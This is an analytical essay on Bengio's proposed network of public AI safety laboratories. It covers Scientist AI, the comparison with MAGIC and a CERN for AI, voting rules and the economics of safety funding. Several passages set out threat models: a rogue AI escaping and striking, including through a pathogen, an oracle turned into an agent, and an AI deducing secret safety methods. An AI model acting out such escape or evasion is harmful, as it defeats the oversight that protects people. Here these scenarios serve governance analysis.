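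Some objections apply to any *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) points out that if one group can build an oracle then others probably can too, that its forecasts can change the events they describe, and that access to it gives people power. On the second point, Bengio's team answers that the predictor can estimate what would happen if someone released a given forecast. Where several forecasts would each come true if released, separate code that people can audit chooses among them.

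The point about access is harder to answer. As the 2025 paper explains, anyone who controls a Scientist AI can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to reach a goal, doing it and reporting what happened. This works even if the AI is functioning correctly. Anyone who stole it from a laboratory could have a very capable rogue AI within days, so the laboratories would need excellent security even if the safety research succeeded completely.

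Companies might not adopt the method. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that economic pressure will keep pushing developers towards autonomous agents, whatever the alternatives. Wiblin asked Bengio why companies weren't investing in Scientist AI if it might be more capable as well as more honest. Bengio replied that they had not yet seen the mathematics and that fierce competition kept them focused on small changes to their current methods. Publicly funded laboratories wouldn't face the same competitive pressure, but they could still be too late, as critics of the work warn.

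### Five laboratories or one

Spreading the work across several laboratories can make an accident more likely. If each laboratory has a 2% chance of producing a rogue AI, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of five laboratories produces one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, almost five times the risk with a single laboratory.

Bengio relies on the other laboratories to stop it. If the chance that they do is s, the network's risk of catastrophe is 9.6% × (1 − s), which is below 2% only if s is more than about 79%.

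| Laboratories | Chance of at least one rogue AI | How often the others must stop it for the network to be safer than one laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | about 50% |
| 5 | 9.6% | about 79% |
| 10 | 18.3% | about 89% |

These thresholds hardly depend on the 2% accident risk. If each laboratory had only a 0.1% chance of an accident, five of them would still need to stop a rogue AI about 80% of the time. For small risks, the threshold with n laboratories is roughly 1 − 1/n, so each new laboratory has to make the network noticeably better at stopping a rogue AI to justify its own risk. Ordinary defences such as police and cybersecurity teams don't change the comparison much, because they would help in both cases.

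It matters more whether belonging to a network changes how careful each laboratory is. If colleagues abroad catch enough mistakes to halve each laboratory's risk to 1%, the threshold for five laboratories falls to about 59%. If rivalry makes the laboratories hurry and the risk rises to 3%, the threshold rises to about 86%. Bengio's mixture of competition and cooperation could lower or raise the risk.

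There is very little evidence about s, the chance that the other laboratories would stop a rogue AI. They would outnumber it and, thanks to sharing, know a lot about how it works. But the rogue AI could choose when to strike, and equal intelligence is not always enough for defence. If it released a new pathogen, four equally clever systems might design a vaccine within hours, but people would still need months to make and distribute it. Stopping 79% of rogue AIs seems achievable if they attack through software, but optimistic if they attack through biology.

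All this assumes that the laboratories fail independently, which is doubtful when they share their methods. Suppose half of each laboratory's 2% risk comes from a shared flaw that would make all five fail at once, leaving none to help. The network then has a 1% risk that it can't reduce. If the laboratories stop 90% of the other accidents, the total risk is about 1.5%, compared with just under 1% if all their failures were independent. If the whole 2% comes from shared flaws, the network is as risky as one laboratory and costs five times as much.

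The laboratories in Bengio's design need to share their progress so that none of them falls behind, but the more they share, the more likely they are to make the same mistake. As a compromise, they could share results and warnings quickly while keeping at least two different basic methods in use. If every laboratory relied on Scientist AI, an error in one of its assumptions could disable all of them at once.

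Having five laboratories instead of one also increases the risk of theft. A thief has more buildings to target, and if the laboratories share their work, a break-in at the worst-protected one exposes the work of all five.

The calculation leaves out the laboratories' purpose, which is to stop rogue AIs from elsewhere. If there is a 10% chance that an outside system causes a catastrophe and the network halves it, the gain is five percentage points. If the five laboratories also stop at least half of the rogue AIs they produce themselves, the risk they add is 4.8% or less, which is smaller than the gain. A single laboratory could provide much of this benefit, but probably not all of it, because the defences have to work in many countries and local experts would understand local systems better.

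### A single joint laboratory

In the same month as Bengio's interview, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed nearly the opposite in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban everyone else from training a system with more than a fixed amount of computation. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ operations, and members would require companies that rent out computing power to enforce it.

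Inside MAGIC, researchers would first try to build systems about as capable as GPT-4 that they could prove to be safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly make the systems more capable, stopping whenever the proof failed. *Taking control* (2023), which sets out a version of the same plan, explains that the worldwide limit on computing would let MAGIC do this research without getting into a race.

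MAGIC is a single point of failure by design, and if its AI went rogue, nothing of similar strength would exist to oppose it. Hausenloy and colleagues accept this risk in exchange for removing the danger everywhere else. But the ban would remove that danger, and it could protect five laboratories as well as one. They come close to acknowledging this when they concede that centralising safety research could slow it down and say they would allow a coordinated network of fewer than ten laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction, though this would somewhat weaken security and control.

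The more important difference between the two proposals is in their assumptions about the rest of the world. MAGIC depends on an effective worldwide ban, and Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether such a ban is politically feasible. Bengio's network is for a world in which the rules have failed somewhere. If states could enforce the ban, a single slow and careful laboratory would be a reasonable choice, because it would have no rival to keep up with. Without the ban, MAGIC would be competing with other laboratories, and it would probably be slow.

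The same is true of most recent plans for a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries share. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) want to give excellent researchers in Europe substantial resources and the freedom to work on trustworthy AI. In an earlier report, the International Center for Future Generations also hoped that such a laboratory would strengthen Europe's economy, build its own frontier AI and help start-ups grow. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) suggests that a group of countries between the two AI superpowers develop advanced AI together, and cites Airbus and CERN as precedents.

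These plans may be good for Europe, but they wouldn't stop American and Chinese companies from developing advanced AI, as MAGIC is meant to. They also mix aims that Bengio wants to keep apart. He rules out companies because they are under pressure to release AI early and to make it act autonomously, and a laboratory that has to produce commercially useful AI for its members will come under the same pressure. However, the economic aims make it easier to persuade governments to pay.

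Some people in the industry support working together at the right moment. In January 2026, an interviewer at Davos asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to stop. He replied, "I think so," and added that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI came close (*Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026)). Getting all the other companies to agree to stop would be the hard part.

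### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Bengio's main argument for secrecy is that attackers could get round published defences. This is convincing for defences that work like a spam filter, since a spammer who knows the filter's rules can write messages that pass. It is less convincing for the methods meant to keep the defenders' own AI safe. Cryptographers have long held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, and they publish their designs so that outsiders can look for flaws. A safety method that works only while it stays secret would be poor protection against an AI that is smarter than its designers and might work it out unaided.

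LawZero has so far followed the cryptographers' practice of publishing work for others to test. It published its theorem with the conditions under which it holds, and anyone with enough computing power can try the test that might refute it. In a classified laboratory, only a few colleagues with security clearance could try it.

Secrecy would also make it harder to learn from accidents. The public knows a good deal about the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI let METR investigate it and publish its findings, though with redactions. A secret laboratory could have a similar accident and nobody outside would hear of it. *AI Safety* is sympathetic to Scientist AI but calls for independent verification and operational controls around it. A secret laboratory could arrange this only by giving the inspectors clearance.

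Problems would be easier to detect in the network than at MAGIC. Laboratories in different countries could inspect one another, and a failure would be harder to conceal because no government would control all of them. At MAGIC, scientists would work in separate compartments, so even colleagues in the same building might not know enough to spot each other's mistakes. But the network's inspectors would probably have similar training and methods, so they might miss flaws that their own laboratories share.

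Secrecy may not last, either. Hausenloy and colleagues note that the United States kept the nature of the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, secret from 1942 to 1946, although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The public did not know, but the Soviet Union did, because it had spies inside the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. This precedent is not reassuring for a laboratory that mainly has to guard against hostile states and skilled criminals.

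Bengio's other reason for secrecy is that safety research can make AI more capable, and Hausenloy and colleagues explain how. Much of a modern AI system is a black box, meaning that nobody understands how it works inside. To make AI safer, researchers might find a way to get the same performance from a much smaller black box. If they published the method, a company could apply it to its largest black box and get a far more powerful system. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore vet research before sharing it even with member countries, which would slow the exchange that Bengio's network relies on.

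Scientist AI makes this problem worse in one respect. LawZero presents it as a strength that accuracy and safety go together, which should make the method attractive to companies. But an improvement in the predictor's safety will then often improve its ability to answer any question, including how to reach a harmful goal. For most of the laboratories' work, it seems sensible to publish general safety methods and keep the details of detection systems secret. That division doesn't settle what to do with a method for making the predictor more accurate. Publishing it would help companies replace their untrustworthy systems, but it would also help others build a dangerous agent, and the laboratories could not take it back.

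## Who would belong and who would control it

Bengio divides three decisions between two bodies with different members: which of the laboratories' methods to publish, which governments receive the secret ones, and what those governments may do with them.

The *umbrella organisation* would coordinate the laboratories, and only democracies would belong to it. In his 2023 essay, Bengio proposes that it set the laboratories' safety standards and governance rules, and perhaps pool their computers and part of their money. It would also work with a second body, representing the whole world, that sets safety rules for every country, including dictatorships and countries that take no part in the research. He wants a link to the United Nations or a similar institution so that a few rich countries do not gain power at the expense of poorer ones.

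Vietnam, for example, would have a say in the global rules and would have to follow them, but it would not see inside the laboratories. This split makes sense because safety rules work better when more countries follow them, but letting more people into the laboratories would make secrets harder to keep. The drawback is that the global body would write rules for a technology whose most advanced examples it might not be allowed to inspect.

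### Why only democracies

Bengio thinks democracies make safer decisions. A dictator can act faster, but is likely to trust a single reading of the situation too much. Bengio compares this to training an AI to keep only the explanation that best fits the data, and he compares democratic debate to the Bayesian method, which weighs every plausible explanation. He adds that authoritarian governments care mainly about staying in power, so they pay less attention to dangers to everyone else.

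Members of a coalition also have a selfish reason to build in safeguards. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a detailed plan from the research organisation Forethought, points out that each member will fear domination by the others and so will demand checks on their power.

These arguments are weaker for secret work. Parliaments, courts and newspapers can only check what they know about, and most members of the US Congress did not know what the Manhattan Project was building. The other member countries would have to do most of the checking in a classified laboratory, so the number of members and their independence from one another may matter more than how democratic each one is.

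The last argument for a coalition is that it insures against a democracy becoming a dictatorship. If the only country with the strongest AI became one, nobody could stand up to it, whereas in a coalition the remaining members would have AI of similar strength. Suppose that each of five members has a 5% chance of turning authoritarian in the next twenty years, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of them do, and so control a majority of the votes, is only about 0.1%, compared with a 5% chance of a dictator controlling all of the AI if only one country had a laboratory. But the chance that at least one member turns authoritarian, which would give a dictator control of some of the AI, is about 23%.

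Whether that is a good exchange depends on how well the other four members could contain the fifth. It also depends on their democracies failing independently of each other, which is doubtful because an economic crisis or a wave of propaganda can damage several at once. The members would also have to be roughly similar in strength, because if one owned most of the computers and its democracy failed, the others would have little to oppose it with.

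### How the club would look from outside

A group of allied countries that developed powerful AI in secret, in close contact with their security agencies, would look to outsiders like a military bloc. Its members could say that they were looking for weaknesses in computer networks only to repair them, but a rival government could not check this. The rival's safest response would be to start its own secret programme, and the defenders would have helped to cause the arms race that Bengio wants to prevent.

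In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) argues that such a coalition could not manage the risk because it could not see what was happening in the countries it excluded, and those countries would feel little obligation to follow rules they had not helped to write. Ryan was responding to a proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in which worldwide participation comes later, if at all. Ryan says that nuclear institutions included rivals as well as friends.

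The objection applies less to Bengio's design, which includes a global body from the start. The nuclear precedent also partly supports him. The Non-Proliferation Treaty treated countries unequally, allowing five to keep their nuclear weapons while the rest promised not to acquire any. It has lasted partly because the others got something in return, including help with civilian nuclear power. Bengio suggested a similar exchange in his *NAIAC written statement* (2023), in which poorer countries would accept international monitoring and get some of the benefits of AI. Forethought's plan is more specific. It reserves 10% of the project's shares for countries that stop training their own frontier AI, with half of those shares divided equally among them and half by population.

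Rivals could also share a laboratory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how hostile countries might build trust by taking turns to increase their investments in a joint laboratory. The more each country spends on the joint project, the less likely it is to have an equally large one hidden elsewhere. A club of democracies gives up this advantage. But universal membership would give the AI to the governments that Bengio trusts least, and Forethought expects a UN-led project to be more vulnerable to Security Council deadlock. Bengio's compromise, which is to share rules but not secrets, seems better than either extreme, provided that outsiders can believe what the club tells them about its intentions.

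Bengio answers their suspicion with the ban on using the laboratories' AI for military or economic dominance. He says that governments should negotiate the funding together, so that they can rule out such aims by common agreement, and that the laboratories' governance should enforce the ban. The members would therefore be policing themselves, which may reassure them but gives outsiders no reason to believe them.

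Bengio's design gives outsiders neither visibility nor a veto, and visibility alone might not be enough. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues that ethics boards and impact assessments fail to restrain military uses of AI because they depend on institutions complying voluntarily, and that someone needs veto power.

The coalition could give non-members some oversight and a limited vote. Inspectors from the global body could check where the laboratories' work goes without learning how it works, somewhat as IAEA inspectors track nuclear material. Non-members could also hold a few seats, with a vote only on transfers to armed forces. The defenders would give up little by agreeing to this if they already intend to keep the ban on such transfers. A member would also find the ban easier to accept if its main rival accepted it too. Bengio's 2023 statement recommends that the United States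 and China both promise not to use powerful AI in military attacks or to destabilise each other's government or economy.

### From Five Eyes to middle powers

Bengio's idea of who should belong has changed a great deal since 2023. In August of that year, he suggested a coalition of like-minded countries, "maybe Five Eyes", the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These countries already know how to share secrets, so they could have started quickly. But an existing spy alliance would have struggled to convince anyone that it was not a bloc. It would also have been poor insurance, because the United States produces about four-fifths of the five countries' combined economic output. The essay published a month later proposed a group of democracies without naming any.

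In the 2024 paper, Bengio was more concerned with abuse of power inside a country. He warned of a *self-coup*, in which a leader already in office uses superintelligence to escape legal limits. He still wanted governments to fund the organisations that develop such AI but keep them at arm's length.

By October 2025, Bengio was telling Canadians to join with like-minded democracies or risk domination by the United States, China and their technology companies (Hemmadi, 2025, *Bengio says Canada can’t go it alone*). The United States, previously a probable founder, was now one of the powers the coalition was meant to balance. The new candidates were the *middle powers*, states such as Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom that have influence but do not lead the AI race.

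In an April 2026 interview with Wiblin, Bengio described the simplest treaty he could imagine for the members. They would agree to develop advanced AI only in a safe way, not to use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily, and to share its benefits. Membership would start with democracies and ideally extend to the whole world. He argued that a varied group is safer than any single government or company because it can survive one bad member.

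The treaty keeps the ban on dominance from 2023, but the ban is hard to reconcile with *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a November 2025 paper by Bengio and 28 others. The paper presents it as a benefit that a partnership of middle powers would "strengthen their military capabilities". The two positions are compatible if members use AI only to defend themselves. However, almost every country describes its armed forces as defensive, so a ban with that exception would need someone to decide what counts as defence.

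In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, Bengio argued for the global body, saying that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". He asked that no company or country develop AI that could cause large-scale harm, and that developers prove to independent experts that a system is safe both to train and to use. His own laboratories would have to pass the same test. Outsiders would not accept the verdict of experts who all came from member countries, but if some came from elsewhere, the laboratories would have to show them part of what they want to keep secret.

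### Whether the middle powers could do it

The *Blueprint* estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. It argues that middle powers could still build frontier AI by pooling their resources and choosing their research well. It also says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure is less encouraging than it looks because it includes researchers who have already left those countries for American companies.

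In Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 66* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said he could not imagine enough middle powers putting substantial money into such a project without quarrelling about who controls it. Bengio accepted that it would be difficult but replied that countries should at least try, to get some practice in governing powerful AI together. This is a good reason to start with a small joint laboratory, where a quarrel would do less damage, but it does not resolve Leicht's doubt about a large one.

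In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht argues that allied democracies should build their own frontier models, at a cost of roughly $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, five American companies will probably spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, much of it on AI. A coalition that followed Leicht's advice would therefore spend less than a fifth as much per year as those companies. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, thinks middle powers should instead give up on complete independence and form partnerships around what each does well.

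Liu's approach could cover part of a humanity defence organisation's work. Middle powers don't need the world's best AI to monitor new pathogens, repair common software or test a safety method. But they would need something close to it to recognise an attack by a frontier system, or to counterbalance a superpower that turned its AI against them.

Middle powers would also have trouble getting others to comply. In June 2026, BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* described a meeting in Ottawa where speakers wanted such a coalition to have authority over AI companies. One policy adviser, anonymous under the meeting's rules, said that if Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacks the necessary chips. The *Blueprint* concedes that American companies sell much of the hardware the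 partnership would need. The coalition would therefore start out dependent on the United States, although its purpose is to avoid that. Some middle powers also don't want to choose between such a coalition and the United States. When the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced work on AI security with France, Germany and Canada, she said that it should not be seen as weakening the relationship with Washington (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

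### What CERN's rules would provide

Bengio's 2024 paper cites CERN and the IAEA as examples of non-governmental bodies, but both are intergovernmental. States created them by treaty and govern them through delegates. CERN is still a useful model because its member governments own it but leave the science to scientists.

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) puts a Council in charge. Each member state has one vote, whatever its size, and most decisions need a simple majority of the states that vote. Two-thirds of all members must agree to appoint or dismiss a laboratory's director-general. Admitting a new country requires a unanimous decision. Staff must not take instructions from any government, and the members promise not to try to influence them.

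States pay in proportion to their average national income over three years, though the Council can cap any one state's share of a programme's cost to prevent a rich country from buying control. A member that owes more than about two years of contributions normally loses its vote.

The largest contributors to an AI network might refuse such terms, since they would be paying billions for the same vote as everyone else. *Lit review of some international organisations* notes that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank have always had weighted voting. The *Blueprint* suggests that members could receive access to the AI in proportion to their contributions. This would make it easier to raise money, but the richest members would then get the most AI, which would again concentrate the power that the coalition was meant to spread.

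CERN must also agree its privileges and immunities with each country that hosts one of its laboratories. Bengio likes that the host countries regulate CERN and in turn have obligations to the IAEA. Similarly, the global body could bind countries to its safety rules, and each country's law could bind the laboratories on its territory. This works only as long as the host country respects its obligations, which is another reason to have laboratories in several countries.

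The most important difference from CERN is secrecy. CERN's convention forbids work for military requirements and requires the organisation to publish its results or make them generally available. The publication rule does much to enforce the military ban, because an army gains little from its country's membership if every other army can read the same papers. A secret network would lack that protection and would have to rely on votes and physical security to enforce its ban on military use.

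CERN's members may also withhold any information whose release they think would harm their security. This exception does little damage in particle physics, but a government in Bengio's network could use it to hide the discoveries that he needs the laboratories to share. Almost any important advance in AI affects national security.

Copying CERN's governance would not settle who should control the organisation, because CERN's Council has never had to control anything that could overthrow a government. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that a "CERN for AI" could be one of the most radical expansions of the power of international organisations in history, and finds no widespread agreement on how to govern it.

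### Keeping companies from taking over

Bengio's laboratories would be non-profit, but they might still need companies to supply chips, data centres and experienced engineers. In his 2024 paper, he considers public-private partnerships that would keep the most advanced work in a secure government setting and release safe products to the market. Forethought proposes a larger role for companies, in which the project would hire one or more of them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. Companies could also buy shares in the project, but only countries would vote.

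A company without a vote would still have influence. The contractor would understand the system far better than the delegates supervising it, who might have to rely on its word that a dangerous shortcut was necessary. A company that rents out the computers could threaten to raise its price or cut off the service. CERN's convention has a modest safeguard worth copying, which allows a director-general to accept gifts only if their conditions do not conflict with the organisation's purposes. Applied to donated computing power, this would exclude a donor who wanted an early look at the results. The laboratories would also need enough engineers of their own to check a contractor's work.

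### An army asks for a discovery

Suppose the umbrella organisation has nine members and has adopted CERN's rules and Bengio's ban on seeking dominance. A laboratory in one member country builds a system that can break into almost any computer network. The other laboratories want to use it to repair the networks of hospitals and power grids. The host country's defence ministry wants it for the army.

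The ministry first asks the laboratory's director, who has to refuse because staff cannot take instructions from a government. The host then takes its request to the council. If it openly asks to lift the ban, it has to amend the treaty, and under CERN's rules every member must accept an amendment, so any one of the other eight can block it.

Instead of seeking an amendment to lift the ban, the host government could argue that the army protects the national power grid, that the system is a countermeasure, and that under Bengio's design laboratories are to pass countermeasures to security agencies. The council would then vote on what the treaty means, which under CERN's default rule would take five votes out of nine. The host would need four allies, instead of the eight needed for an amendment. A member that disagreed could take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, but the court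 often takes years, and the army would have the system before the ruling.

Other designs distribute the power to block decisions differently. In Forethought's plan, the United States has 52% of the votes, the other eight founding countries have 15% between them, and later members and countries in good standing have the rest. Decisions about deploying AI need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lets a technical body act quickly but allows any member of its Executive Council to veto the body's actions.

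| Rule | What it takes to give the system to the army | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| CERN, ordinary decision | Five of nine members | Any five members |
| CERN, change to the treaty | All nine members | Any one member |
| Forethought, major decision | Two-thirds of the votes and six of nine founders | The United States, or any four founders |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | A decision of the technical body that nobody vetoes | Any one member of the Executive Council |

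Forethought's rule would limit the United States, since four small founders could refuse an American request. It would give much less power to countries that join later, because the founders together hold 67% of the votes, just over two-thirds, and later members could never block anything all the founders agreed on.

Under the draft treaty, action comes first and any veto comes afterwards. This suits decisions that can be reversed, such as disconnecting a suspicious data centre, but not the transfer of a tool for attack, because a veto cannot get the tool back once an army has copied it. A sensible charter would let a majority approve sending repairs to power grids, but require every member's consent before any tool for attack is transferred. The drawback is that one member could hold up a necessary transfer or demand a favour for allowing it.

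Suppose the host loses the vote and sends soldiers to the laboratory. The penalties in CERN's convention are weak against this. Six of the nine members could expel the host, but it would keep what it had taken. If it withdrew instead, its withdrawal would take effect only at the end of the following financial year, so it might continue to receive the other laboratories' discoveries for one to two years. A network with dangerous secrets would need to be able to cut off a member the same day.

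Forethought therefore adds physical barriers, mainly to stop the United States from seizing the project. It would encrypt the *model weights*, the numbers that contain what an AI system has learned, and divide them among the founders so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. Leaders of every founding country could also shut down the data centres. Soldiers who seized a building would then get only an encrypted fragment of the weights and computers that no longer worked.

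These barriers have gaps. Forethought itself says that the encryption depends on technical feasibility, and a running system has to be unlocked somewhere, where it could be stolen. The engineers would also remember how they built it. If an attack cut off four of the nine founders, the other five could not unlock the defensive AI to respond. Lowering the requirement to four would fix this, but then a country would need only three accomplices to take the system.

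Bengio relies mainly on the other laboratories, which would know about the discovery and could use it to protect their own countries. They could also threaten to exclude the host from everything they discovered later. This threat should work for most discoveries, because AI advances so fast that a stolen system would soon be out of date, and the host would lose more than it gained. The threat would fail for a system so powerful that its owner no longer needed anyone else's discoveries.

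## Why the public should pay for safety research

A network of laboratories can exclude a country only from benefits it can withhold. The network could refuse to send a former member its latest software repairs, but if it stopped a rogue AI from spreading, it could not avoid protecting that country too. Economists call this kind of protection a *public good* because everyone benefits whether or not they pay, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Street lighting and a stable climate are other examples. The first reason for public funding is that public goods tempt people into *free riding*, which means enjoying them while leaving others to pay.

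### Why ten countries might pay nothing

If ten countries could fund safety research, and each gained 0.3 from every 1 that anyone spent, each unit spent would return 3 to the group. But the country that spent it would get back only 0.3, a loss of 0.7. This is true however much the others spend, so a government that considered only its own gain would spend nothing, and the other nine would reason the same way.

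| Countries that each pay 1 | Net gain of each payer | Net gain of each country that pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | – |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

Suppose n countries can each pay for safety research, and every unit spent gives each country a benefit of r units. The group gains whenever n × r is more than 1, but the country that pays gains only when r itself is more than 1. With ten countries and any r between 0.1 and 1, all would be better off if everyone paid than if nobody did, but each would do best as the only one not paying. With 190 countries, this free-rider problem starts at an r of about 0.005.

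But countries differ in size, and one with a big enough stake may pay by itself. If one country gains 1.2 from each unit and the other nine gain 0.2 each, the group's return is still 3, but the large country makes a profit of 0.2 on every unit it buys, and the others benefit for free. The economist Mancur Olson described this pattern in 1965 as the exploitation of the great by the small.

The large country will still stop too early. Suppose the first billion spent on research returns 3 billion to the group, and each further billion returns 0.4 billion less than the one before. The large country receives 40% of the benefit, so it gets back 1.2 billion from the first billion, 1.04 billion from the second and 0.88 billion from the third. It will therefore stop after the second, although the group would gain from each of the first five. Under the general rule Paul Samuelson gave in 1954, spending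 should continue until the benefit of one more unit, added up over everybody, falls to its cost.

A single country might have a very large stake in preventing human extinction. US regulators value the prevention of one death at about $13 million. If $1 billion of research lowered the chance that everyone dies by a hundredth of a percentage point, it would save 34,000 American lives on average, worth about $440 billion. The United States should then fund the research even if no other country contributes, and so should much smaller countries. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued similarly in 2023 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only people alive today, justifies governments spending far more on preventing catastrophes than they do now.

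Free riding can't be the whole explanation for low spending, because a government that believed those numbers would have paid already. Most governments probably doubt that the risk is so large or that research would reduce it by so much, and nobody can give them a reliable estimate of the reduction. Free riding matters most if the research is worth its cost to the world but not to any single country.

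### Asteroids, sea walls and AI

The damage from free riding also depends on how countries' efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases in 1983, and Scott Barrett applied similar distinctions to international problems in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*

- *Total effort*: everyone's contributions add up, as they do when countries cut carbon emissions.
- *Best shot*: only the largest contribution counts, because one success protects all.
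- *Weakest link*: only the smallest contribution counts. Hirshleifer imagined a low island where each inhabitant maintains a stretch of the sea wall, and the water comes in wherever the wall is lowest.

If nine countries contribute 2 each and a tenth contributes 8, the group gets 26 under total effort, 8 under best shot and 2 under weakest link. The example with ten equal countries was a case of total effort. A best-shot good needs only one willing funder. With a weakest-link good such as a flood wall, free riding is less tempting because a country that neglects its own stretch gets flooded too, but some countries cannot afford their stretch. The campaign against smallpox, for example, had to reach every country where the disease remained, and foreign donors paid about a third of the roughly $300 million cost.

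Defence against asteroids is a best-shot good that governments do fund. In September 2022, NASA's DART mission deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres across that circles a larger one. The crash shortened the asteroid's nearly twelve-hour orbit by about half an hour, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. The mission cost about $325 million, and the United States paid nearly all of it, although the technique could protect everyone.

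Finding the asteroids is more of a joint effort. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which grew out of a United Nations recommendation, connects observatories in many countries. In January 2025 it warned that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 had more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The estimate rose to about 3% in February before further observations brought it down almost to zero.

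Spending has fallen short even on asteroid defence. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020, but by 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half. Yet asteroids are an easy case, because astronomers can calculate the odds of an impact, no company profits from making one more likely, and NASA did not have to persuade anyone else to use DART, its asteroid-deflection spacecraft.

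AI safety research resembles asteroid defence only in its first stage, which is finding a reliable method for building safe AI. Such a method would be a best-shot good, because one team could invent it and publish it for everybody. Nobody knows which team that will be, so it makes sense to fund several. If five independent teams each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 41%. A government can still free ride on this research, since it will be able to read the published method whoever paid for it.

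Getting everyone to use the method is closer to a weakest-link problem, and for deliberate misuse it is almost exactly one. A terrorist looking for help with a pathogen will choose the AI system with the poorest safeguards, so excellent safeguards on the other systems achieve little.

Incomplete adoption of a safety method matters a bit less for accidents. If ten developers each have a 2% chance of producing a rogue AI, the chance of at least one rogue AI is about 18%. A method that cuts each developer's chance to 0.2% would lower the total to just under 4% if nine developers adopted it, and to 2% if all ten did. Adoption by nine is therefore well worth having, although the one remaining developer would then be responsible for about half of the remaining risk.

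Public funders can pay for the invention of safety methods and help developers who cannot afford to adopt them. They can also favour methods that are cheap to use, such as a guardrail that fits onto an existing AI system. But free research will not persuade a company to adopt a safe method if it expects to lose its lead over a rival by doing so. Getting such a company to adopt the method takes rules and some way of checking that companies follow them.

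A coalition could keep the proposed laboratories' secret countermeasures from countries that don't pay. Economists call such things *club goods*, and clubs have less trouble with free riding because they can charge for membership. However, the coalition would have good reason to give away many of the repairs, because a rogue AI could attack its members from unprotected computers elsewhere.

### What Bengio means by a global public good

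In a December 2025 essay for the Digitalist Papers, Bengio argued that societies will flourish alongside transformative AI only if they recognise that its risks are global and manage it as a global public good. He had been making the point in talks that year. In slides for one talk, available on the European Systemic Risk Board's website, he concluded that AGI "cannot be managed solely by market forces and national competition". In another, summarised in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* by the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, he asked for a collective choice to put safety first, so that competition between companies and countries would not compromise the public interest.

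This goes further than the economists' argument. By their definition, advanced AI is not a public good, because its owner can refuse to serve people who don't pay, and a chip that is answering one person's question is not available for another's. Markets supply such goods in large quantities. The public goods are published knowledge of how to make AI safe and the absence of a catastrophe. Economists expect markets to supply too little of both, which is a reason to fund safety research publicly but implies nothing about who should own the AI.

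Bengio says in his slides that AGI *should be* a global public good. This is a political demand that everyone should share in its benefits and have a say in its use, and people can accept either this demand or the economic argument without accepting the other. He can't mean that powerful AI should be freely available like street lighting, since he wants to restrict access to the most dangerous systems to a small number of trusted people. The public control and shared benefits he wants depend much more on how states govern the laboratories than on who pays for them.

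### How much money goes to safety

In May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors called in the journal *Science* for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. Bengio had asked the US Senate for more the year before, when he called for spending as much on safety as on everything else.

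The theory of public goods does not imply a target of a third. Under Samuelson's rule, the right amount of research depends on how much the next unit would reduce the risk, so the right share could be much smaller than a third, or larger. The target is easy to remember, and the amount it requires grows as companies spend more on AI, but it is also easy to manipulate. Making a chatbot follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its sales, so a company could get much closer to a third by reclassifying such work as safety research.

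Funding announced in 2025 and 2026 gives an idea of the scale of independent safety research. In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) contributed C$1 million to the Alignment Project, a fund of about C$29 million (£15.9 million) run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The other backers included a British government research agency, philanthropists and Amazon's cloud computing business. The project offers research grants of up to C$1.8 million, free computing and private investment for start-ups. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million over three to seven years to reduce the risks of advanced AI, according to *Deutscher Tech-Investor Jan Beckers stellt 50 Millionen Euro bereit* (2026). The largest sums went to Bengio's own organisation, LawZero.

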